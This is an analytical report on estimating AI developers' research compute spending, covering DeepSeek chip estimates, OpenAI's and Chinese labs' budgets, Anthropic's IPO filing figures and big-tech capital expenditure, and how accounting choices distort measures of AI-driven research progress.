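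In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* added a new kind of evidence, drawn from the models' published weights. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which depend partly on the chip that generates them. Traces of these numbers in both V4 models matched Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. This shows which chips DeepSeek started the models on, but only suggests which ones it used for the rest of the training.

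Unemployment Labs then estimated how many chips the final runs used, based on parameters, tokens and an assumed utilization of 35%. Its estimate for the larger model, V4-Pro, was 2,000–2,500 Blackwell chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000–2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. At Unemployment Labs' price of about $70,000 per chip, the V4-Pro cluster would cost $140–175 million to buy.

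The $140–175 million is a purchase price, while V3's $5.6 million is two months' rent, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that DeepSeek's costs had risen about thirtyfold. At $32,000 per chip, the V3 cluster would have cost $66 million to buy, which means the purchase cost rose two- to threefold.

Unemployment Labs also thinks that the four Chinese developers whose models matched Blackwell have probably spent billions on export-controlled chips, but it gives much less support for this than for its chip identifications. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek had raised nearly $16 billion. DeepSeek can therefore afford to spend on that scale now, but the funding doesn't show how much it spent on V3.

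### Valid and invalid comparisons

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The comparison is fair because both figures cover only a final training run. Llama's training compute was also 11 or 12 times V3's, so DeepSeek got about as much computation out of each GPU-hour as Meta did, and saved money by needing less computation. Most of the saving came from V3 using 37 billion parameters for each token, compared with Llama's 405 billion.

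At $2 an hour, the Llama run would cost $62 million. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek's Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia's $5 trillion dominance?* gives a similar figure, $60 million, and compares it with $6 million for R1, though that was the cost of V3. It also says that OpenAI "has invested billions into its models". The comparison with Meta is reasonable, but the one with OpenAI sets a single training run against years of company spending.

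*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would mean those models cost about $280 million each. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech's massive* compares the $294,000 figure for R1 with a projection by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion. The second figure is about 340,000 times the first, but this compares the cost of one past stage of training with the projected cost of an entire future model.

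Such mistakes can badly distort an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on a final run, and a year later a second developer produces an equally good model for $20 million, at the same price per FLOP. Efficiency has tripled, a growth rate of 1.10. Now suppose the first developer's final run was a tenth of its yearly research compute spending, roughly the share Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024. An analyst who compares the first developer's $600 million yearly total with the second's $20 million final run will find a thirtyfold gain, a growth rate of 3.40.

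Growth in compute and staff can't explain the extra 2.30, so all of it goes into the residual. If those inputs explained all of the real 1.10, AI contributed nothing, but the analyst would attribute two-thirds of the measured progress to it. If the error were reversed, and the analyst compared $60 million for the first developer's run with $200 million for the second's yearly total, efficiency would seem to have fallen by 70%.

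Even a fair comparison of two training runs doesn't establish a trend. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, only five months before V3, which is too short a time for training methods across the industry to have become 11 times better. Much of the gap reflects differences in design between the two companies. An analyst who read the gap as progress over time would also see a sudden acceleration around the start of 2025, which is when Whitfill and Wu stop assuming that AI contributed no research labor.

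## How much compute goes to experiments: OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

DeepSeek left its experiments out of the V3 figure and has never published what they cost. Analysts have estimated spending on experimental compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai by subtracting the estimated cost of each company's final training runs from its research compute spending over a year. At OpenAI in 2024, experimental compute cost about nine times as much as the final runs.

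### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which $5 billion went to research and just under $2 billion to serving users. Only about $500 million of the research money paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced.

The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years. The figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. Epoch AI checked the totals against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and found that $1.8 billion of inference implied a plausible margin of 50%. This is a loose check, because inference costs of $1.2 billion or $2.4 billion would also have left a believable margin.

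The $1 billion is the hardest number to interpret because it is amortized, meaning the cost is spread over several years. A $1 billion charge in 2024 could therefore represent more spending than that. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. The last column below shows how much research compute spending would have grown by 2025, when it reached about $9 billion according to Epoch AI's reading of The Information's projections.

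| Assumption about the $1 billion | Research compute, 2024 | Share of final runs | Growth to $9 billion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was the full amount spent | $4 billion | 12.5% | 2.25× |
| Half of the amount spent (two years) | $5 billion | 10% | 1.8× |
| A quarter of the amount spent (four years) | $7 billion | 7% | 1.3× |

Doubling the charge also assumes that none of it came from spending in 2023. If OpenAI spent a third as much on this item in 2023 as in 2024, then under a two-year schedule the 2024 amount would be $1.5 billion, not $2 billion. It's unclear what OpenAI was amortizing. Companies usually amortize things they own, such as chips, but OpenAI rented nearly all of its compute in 2024.

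To get the amount to subtract, Epoch AI estimated the cost of training each model that OpenAI released or announced between roughly April 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the hours of training and the hourly price per chip, because it had evidence about the cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. For the other models, it guessed a range of training FLOP. The table converts those ranges to dollars using illustrative values of 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour.

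| Model | Epoch AI's range (10th to 90th percentile) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at $1.50–$3 an hour | $130 million–$1.2 billion |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP | $14–70 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24–10^25 FLOP | $1–14 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 10^24–10^26 FLOP | $1–140 million |
| Reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and others) | 1–30% of their base models' compute | Up to $25 million |
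| Other models, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | Up to $70 million |

GPT-4.5's cost is unlikely to be at either end of its range, since the number of chips, the number of days and the price would all have to be low or all high. The midpoints of those three ranges give about $390 million, so most of the $500 million is the estimated cost of this one model. The $200 million in Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 is about half of that $390 million, though according to a footnote there, GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4.

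The conclusion that final runs were a minority of the $5 billion holds despite these uncertainties, though the 10% figure is much less certain. If every model were at the top of its range and chips cost $3 an hour, the final runs would total about $1.7 billion, or about a third of the $5 billion.

OpenAI's labels don't match the split between experiments and final runs. The documents gave $1 billion for research and $3 billion for "training". If Epoch AI's cost estimate is right, at least $2.5 billion of the training figure can't have gone to final runs. Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so it adds the two together. Whitfill and Wu's one-to-three ratio of research to training compute seems to come from these figures. If so, it reflects an accounting distinction that no outsider understands, and the ratio of experiments to final runs was closer to nine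 to one.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 could have been unusual. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents include their spending on research compute. They also publish most of their models, which makes the final training runs easier to estimate.

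| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source for research compute | Investor documents, through the press | Listing documents | Listing documents |
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
| Release period of the models counted | About April 2024–March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
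| Share of final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The release periods start a quarter after the spending periods because a company pays for a model's training some months before releasing it. This one-quarter lag is an assumption. In a separate comparison of company spending, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's research compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves $33 million for the half-year before. Because Z.ai's spending rose more than fivefold between those periods, moving the spending period by a quarter can change its result considerably.

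For MiniMax, the same comparison gives $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's $141 million for those three quarters plus one more. Both figures can't be right unless the sources define research compute differently. If the four-quarter total were $170 million, the share spent on final runs would fall from 23% to 19%.

Denain and Wu also had to guess the training cost of MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02. Their median is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They defend this estimate by noting that Hailuo brought in a third of MiniMax's revenue, but revenue is weak evidence of training cost. If the Hailuo models are left out of the calculation, MiniMax's share drops to 12%, with an interval of 6% to 24%. That is too low, because the research compute in the denominator still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

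All of these shares depend on the rental price and utilization that Denain and Wu assumed when they calculated the cost of final runs from FLOP. The research totals are real payments, so if MiniMax paid twice the assumed price, the share of its final runs doubles. Such errors don't average out across a company's models, so Denain and Wu rightly apply the same price and utilization to all models in each of their 50,000 simulated draws. Z.ai's total covers only fees paid to outside suppliers, not the company's own hardware, so the true share of final runs is probably lower than 12%.

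These are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would be different because chips sit idle between experiments and jobs crash. For example, if final runs take 10% of the spending at 40% utilization and everything else runs at 20%, final runs perform 18% of the FLOP.

Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' results. Such companies would spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Estimates for three companies, with intervals this wide, can't settle the question. If the idea is true, a developer's ratio of experiments to final runs would change as it caught up or fell behind, which would complicate attribution.

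### OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025

A better source for OpenAI appeared in June 2026, when the independent journalist Ed Zitron (2026) published figures from audited financial documents he had seen, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times confirmed the figures with people familiar with the matter, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Zitron had shared the figures with the newspaper, so it didn't discover them independently. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* fairly describes the accounts as "reported, not filed".

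| Expense, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |

The closest of these figures to research compute is the $10.59 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development, though none is labeled that way. Zitron believes this is most likely the cost of training OpenAI's models. Most of the money probably did buy compute, since Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier, but it probably covered experiments as well as training, and perhaps staff use of OpenAI's own models.

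On that reading, OpenAI spent at least 18% more on research compute than the $9 billion projected earlier. The amount may be higher, because the figure excludes spending with other cloud companies. It must be well below the $19.18 billion spent on research and development, which also includes researchers' pay. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported in *OpenAI's First Half Results* that stock payments to employees were among OpenAI's largest expenses in the first half of 2025. Using all research and development spending as a measure of compute would therefore include a large amount of pay.

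Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts 2025 at about $17 billion. That is close to the $16.6 billion Microsoft received from OpenAI for research and cost of revenue, but the split between the two is less clear. Epoch AI divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, which would mean about $8.3 billion for research, whereas research makes up 64% of the payments to Microsoft. OpenAI may classify some inference as research, or Epoch AI may be relying on older projections.

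OpenAI's audited accounts also suggest that its research compute in 2024 was closer to Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion than to the $7 billion implied by the four-year schedule. Research and development cost $7.81 billion that year, so $7 billion of research compute would have left only $0.8 billion for researchers' pay and everything else. Epoch AI's figure leaves a more believable $2.8 billion. This comparison assumes that the audited accounts don't also spread research compute over several years.

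So even audited accounts give only a range for research compute. Anthropic's prospectus does give a figure for compute and infrastructure, $7.33 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

### Why other series can't replace research compute

Compute for final training runs is the easiest data to get, but it probably fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 while OpenAI's research spending rose. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so the claim that it fell rests on Epoch AI's judgment. There is better evidence that research spending rose, because OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft in 2025 exceeded all three estimates of its 2024 spending on research compute.

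Epoch AI explains why the two series can move in opposite directions. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance with only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. This made the final run cheaper, but research became more expensive because OpenAI had to run many experiments to make the new methods work. Experiments are slower and more expensive on large models, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it used a smaller model and scaled up post-training as far as its time and compute allowed.

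Suppose GPT-5's final run took half as much compute as GPT-4.5's. A study that treats research compute as a fixed multiple of final-run compute would record a log growth rate of −0.69. The rise in research compute spending from $5 billion to $9 billion is a log growth rate of +0.59, so the study's figure would be 1.28 too low. With r equal to 1 and compute's weight a at 0.6, the residual would be 0.77 too large. The study would find that efficiency had more than doubled for no measured reason, and AI assistance would be an obvious explanation.

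Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. If it did, the same study would then record a surge in research compute and subtract too much for it, and might conclude that AI's contribution had disappeared.

Total compute is a safer substitute because it at least includes experiments, but the share spent on research changes. Research made up about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, by Epoch AI's breakdown, and between half and two-thirds in 2025. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's total compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Its research compute spending grew more slowly from 2024 to 2025, by a factor of 1.8 if the projection was right, or 2.1 if the payments to Microsoft are a better measure.

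These growth rates are in dollars. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If research used 74% of the first stock and half of the second, research compute roughly tripled while spending on it only about doubled, because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar. A study that used the spending data without correcting for price would miss about a third of the growth in research compute on a logarithmic scale.

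### Inside the experiments

Epoch AI estimates experimental compute by subtracting the compute used for final training runs from the total, so the result also includes any final-run compute that the estimate misses. For example, if OpenAI finished a training run in late 2024 and released the model the following summer, this method counts that run as an experiment.

Deciding whether to release a model can have the same effect. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt to build GPT-5. If OpenAI had been disappointed with the result and kept it private, about $390 million would have been counted as spending on experiments instead of final runs. The share for final runs would have dropped from 10% to about 2%, even though OpenAI had used its chips in the same way.

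Ablations and small-scale tests are the part that best matches research input. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of how easily labor can replace compute showed that the number and size of these experiments matter as well as their total cost, but no developer publishes either.

Failed runs cost money without producing a model, although they may teach researchers something. If AI tools catch more bugs before a run starts, the same budget pays for more useful experiments. Total spending wouldn't change, so this part of AI's contribution would end up in the residual.

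Synthetic data makes it harder to separate experiments from final runs. When a developer replaces web text with text that its own models wrote, it moves work out of the final run, which then looks more efficient than the whole process was. Unreleased teacher models, like the one DeepSeek used for V3, have the same effect.

Denain and Wu say a lack of reliable data on compute spending limits further work of this kind, and they hoped that share listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would supply it. The existing estimates cover a single twelve-month period for each of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, so they give no growth rates. The leaked accounts give a rough total for OpenAI in 2025, but a second estimate would also need the cost of that year's final training runs, including GPT-5's, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

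## Anthropic's share prospectus: the first official accounts of a frontier developer

Until autumn 2026, outsiders knew about Anthropic's spending only from leaks. On October 26 the company published a prospectus, which companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that no other standalone frontier AI developer had listed its shares. MiniMax and Z.ai listed earlier but are much smaller, xAI is part of SpaceX, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

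### From draft to listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. The public version of October 26 contained accounts up to June 30 and many blanks. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Anthropic had left its table of contractual obligations empty through five confidential amendments. Under SEC rules, the June accounts would have become too old on November 13, so Anthropic needed to add third-quarter accounts, which it did in an amendment on November 2.

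Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026) reports that the SEC declared the registration effective the next day and that Anthropic priced the shares at $83. Trading began on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026) reports that the sale closed on November 20, with 1.127 billion shares sold for about $93.5 billion before fees.

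As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts and audited annual ones. But compute isn't a standard line in company accounts, so Anthropic could stop reporting a total for it.

### Spending by period

The table combines figures from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which carried Reuters' report on a draft of the prospectus, with figures from later reports on the public versions. Operating expenses for the two half-years were calculated by adding the operating loss to revenue.

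| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | All operating expenses | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.33 billion | $12.65 billion | Yes |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $3.3 billion | No |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $17.0 billion | No |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | $17.5 billion | No |

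US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the accounts for parts of a year are unaudited. Even for 2025, the auditor's opinion covers the financial statements but not every number in the prospectus, so a compute total drawn from several expense lines may have been checked less thoroughly.

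Anthropic's quarterly compute spending can be calculated from growth rates and ratios in press reports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, which puts compute spending at $5.56 billion for that quarter and leaves $3.39 billion for the first. Compute costs were four times their year-earlier level in the second quarter and 4.82 times their year-earlier level in the third, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) for the third-quarter figure. Spending in the other quarters can be calculated from these ratios and the 2025 total.

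| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Growth from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.94 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $1.39 billion | 1.48× |
| Q3 2025 | $2.05 billion | 1.48× |
| Q4 2025 | $2.95 billion | 1.44× |
| Q1 2026 | $3.39 billion | 1.15× |
| Q2 2026 | $5.56 billion | 1.64× |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | 1.78× |

Annual figures would hide the slow first quarter of 2026 and the surge after it. This pattern probably reflects when suppliers delivered capacity more than when Anthropic's researchers wanted it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense as the capacity becomes available.

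### How much went to research

An attribution study needs research compute, which the filing doesn't give. Tom's Hardware estimated it for the two half-years by subtraction. It started with all compute and took away the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Then it took away the most that free access to Claude could have cost:

> $8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

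| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Research and development expense, at most | $2.1 billion | $11.5 billion |

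The $5.93 billion is a minimum because the amount for free access is a maximum. The cost of revenue may also include things other than compute, in which case serving customers accounted for even less of the compute bill.

But this minimum applies only to what Anthropic charged to these activities in its accounts. The company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. Suppose Anthropic keeps spare chips for busy hours and lets researchers use them at night. It could count their cost as customer service, as research, or as some of each. If paying customers accounted for 35% of the pool instead of the 27% in the accounts, the minimum would drop to about $5.2 billion without any change in what the chips did.

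The last row of the table is a rougher calculation, because Tom's Hardware reports that research and development expense rose about fivefold but gives no amount. It also reports that partner fees and marketing were about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or $3.1 billion. Subtracting that and the cost of revenue from all operating expenses leaves $11.5 billion for research and development plus general administration. The same steps give $2.1 billion for the first half of 2025. The resulting 5.4-fold rise is roughly consistent with the reported one.

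If all of the $5.93 billion belongs to research and development, compute made up at least half of that expense. This share is a first estimate of a, compute's weight in the growth-accounting equation, but it has two problems. First, the $5.93 billion includes internal use, which the equation counts as AI assistance, so a could be below one half. Second, an input's weight equals its share of spending only if the developer can buy as much of each input as it wants. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". It wasn't short of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. If researchers would have used more chips at the going price but couldn't get them, compute's true weight is higher than its share of spending.

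The estimates also show that research compute grew faster than total compute. Between the two half-years, total spending on compute rose 3.8-fold, while the part for training, research and internal use rose between 4.5-fold and 5.5-fold, depending on how much free access cost. A study that uses total compute as a stand-in for research compute would therefore underestimate growth in research compute at Anthropic and overestimate it at OpenAI, where research's share fell.

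### Testing the earlier estimates

The filing lets readers check estimates that outsiders had based on leaks. Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from projections that The Information reported in December 2025. The company then expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information also reported $4.1 billion for training models and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI treated the $4.1 billion as research compute and the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference.

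| 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Filed | Estimate too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% |
| Everything else | $2.9 billion | $5.32 billion | 45% |
| All expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% |

Epoch AI's compute estimate covers training and the cost of serving paying customers, while the filed total covers every use, including free access. Free access took at most 5% of compute in the first half of 2025 and at most 7% a year later. Applied to the whole of 2025, those maximum shares come to $0.4–0.5 billion, close to the $0.53 billion gap between the two figures. Epoch AI's estimate may therefore have been almost exactly right for the costs it covered.

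Epoch AI's division of compute between research and inference is harder to check. Anthropic's gross margin was 12% in the first half of 2025. To reach 40% for the year, it would have needed about 50% in the second half, which is plausible because it reached 85% in the first half of 2026.

The 45% error in the other expenses probably comes more from differing definitions than from bad information. EBITDA excludes depreciation and amortization, and the version companies show investors usually excludes stock-based pay too. The filed total includes all of these. Stock-based pay is a large item at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's adjusted results exclude it, along with donation-matching charges. Anthropic had an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion that quarter and an unadjusted loss of $0.57 billion. Donations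 explain $2.0 billion of the difference, which leaves about $1.1 billion of stock-based pay in three months.

An analyst who used Epoch AI's leftover $2.9 billion as the upper limit on Anthropic's wage bill would have set the limit far too low and overestimated a, compute's share of research spending. With $4.1 billion of research compute, a is 0.59 if other costs are $2.9 billion and 0.44 if they are $5.32 billion. Neither is a good estimate, since the other costs include marketing and administration, but the difference shows how much an accounting definition can change this weight.

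An earlier leak to Ed Zitron, who later obtained OpenAI's accounts, is also consistent with the prospectus, though this was an easy test. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* (2025), published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, put Anthropic's bill from Amazon's cloud business at $1.35 billion for 2024 and $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on compute in those nine months, so Amazon would have received about 61% of it. Compute spending in 2024 was about a third of the 2025 figure, so Amazon's share that year would have been around 55%. Both shares are plausible for a company that also rented from Google.

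The newsletter also quotes a report that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, more than half of it on a one-off payment for access to data centers. That payment was larger than the year's total compute expense of about $2.4 billion, so much of it must have paid for capacity that Anthropic used later. Using the cash figure to measure compute in 2024 would greatly overstate that year's level and greatly understate growth in 2025.

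### Why dollars are not compute

Even exact spending figures give the wrong growth rate for compute if prices change. In the third quarter of 2026, $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill was for capacity under short-term commitments. Customers wanted more than the company had, so it rented extra chips at short notice. The prospectus says this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, but doesn't give the difference.

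The effect is easy to calculate for any assumed premium. The remaining $4.9 billion already bought capacity at ordinary prices, so:

> compute bought, valued at multi-year prices = $4.9 billion + $5.0 billion ÷ (1 + premium)

If the premium was 50%, the quarter's $9.9 billion bill covered what would have cost $8.2 billion at multi-year prices, or 17% less. If the premium was 100%, the same purchases would have cost $7.4 billion at multi-year prices, or 25% less.

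That makes a big difference to growth over a single quarter. Spending rose 1.78-fold from the second quarter. If Anthropic had no short-term capacity in the second quarter, the amount of compute rose only 1.48-fold with the smaller premium and 1.33-fold with the larger one. Higher prices would then account for between a third and a half of the increase in spending, on a logarithmic scale. If Anthropic already had some short-term capacity, the correction would be smaller.

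If research paid the same average price as everything else, a study that took the spending figures at face value, with r equal to 1 and a at 0.6, would subtract too much for compute. Its residual for the quarter would be too small by 0.11 or 0.17, whereas efficiency growth of 2.5 times a year is only 0.23 a quarter. The error could therefore hide a real contribution from AI while Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that AI might soon dramatically accelerate its progress.

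Anthropic has not disclosed its rule for dividing the cost of the shared pool, so it is unclear whether research was charged the average price. If Anthropic assigned the cost of all the expensive capacity to serving customers, its research figures would need no correction for the premium. If it spread the cost evenly, research would look more expensive even if researchers got no extra chips.

Over longer periods, prices usually move the other way. The next table shows how much compute could have grown between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, when spending rose 4.8-fold. The 30% fall in multi-year prices is only an example, and the table assumes that Anthropic had no short-term capacity in 2025.

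| Change in multi-year prices over the year | Compute growth with a 50% premium | Compute growth with a 100% premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 3.6× |
| Down 30% | 5.7× | 5.2× |

The highest of these is 1.6 times the lowest. A physical measure would avoid the problem, but Tom's Hardware found no figure for power capacity in the filing. It also found no breakdown by chip, though Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If the whole third-quarter bill were for renting Nvidia H100s at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each, the range Denain and Wu use, it would pay for between 1.5 and 3 million of them running all quarter. Epoch AI is also less certain about Anthropic's stock of chips than about OpenAI's.

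### Four times a year, and three at OpenAI

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an increase of slightly more than fourfold a year.

Spending didn't grow steadily, though. It rose about 5.6-fold from 2023 to 2024, threefold from 2024 to 2025, and 4.3-fold between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. A study that applied the average growth rate to every year would overestimate compute growth in 2025 by 0.29 on a logarithmic scale. With the same r and a as before, its residual would be 0.17 too small for 2025 and slightly too large for 2026, so AI's contribution would seem to have increased between the two years even if it hadn't changed.

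Applying one company's rate to the other would cause an error of the same size, since fourfold and threefold growth also differ by 0.29.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

The prospectus also gives amounts that Anthropic has contracted to spend in future. Several totals have been reported, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that the earlier ones aren't interchangeable.

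| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus, reported in September | Spending over a decade, about 80% of it impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware's sum of the deals named on October 26 | Minimums, upper limits and estimates added together |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of November 2 | Signed purchase commitments and leases |
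| $900.9 billion | Later amendment | Signed purchase commitments and leases |

The last figure comes from Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), which adds that another $150–175 billion of deals have no fixed dollar amount and are not in the total. Tom's Hardware's sum includes such deals, for Google's and AMD's chips. Without them, the named deals come to about $637 billion, some $258 billion less than the total Anthropic gave a week later. New contracts and deals that the October filing didn't describe must account for most of the gap. An outsider who added up every contract named in the October filing would have missed more than a quarter of the commitments.

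Anthropic's largest named commitment is $161.2 billion in rent to Broadcom for Google-designed chips. Its contract with SpaceX's AI unit is worth up to $120.5 billion. At full delivery, that contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, which could nearly double Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill. After the first months of 2027, either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic's commitments are a poor measure of its research compute, because they also cover serving customers and some run to 2045. They do give a rough check on whether its compute spending can keep growing fourfold a year. Anthropic spent about $21.8 billion on compute in the twelve months to September 2026. Fourfold growth would raise that to $87 billion over the next twelve months. Of the commitments, $69.8 billion falls due in that period, and short-term capacity could cover the rest. A second year of fourfold growth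 would add $349 billion, bringing the two-year total to about $436 billion. That is close to the $447.5 billion Anthropic has committed for the whole period to the end of 2030. If it signs no more large contracts, its growth in compute spending will have to slow well before then.

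## Capital expenditure and chip counts: Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI don't publish their own accounts, because each belongs to a larger company. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) report capital expenditure, which is the closest they come to reporting compute. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, also report capital expenditure.

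### Record spending, loosely defined

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital expenditure of about $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | First nine months | Company's forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $175.7 billion | About $220 billion |
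| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $132.0 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $106 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $83.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $497 billion | $720–740 billion |

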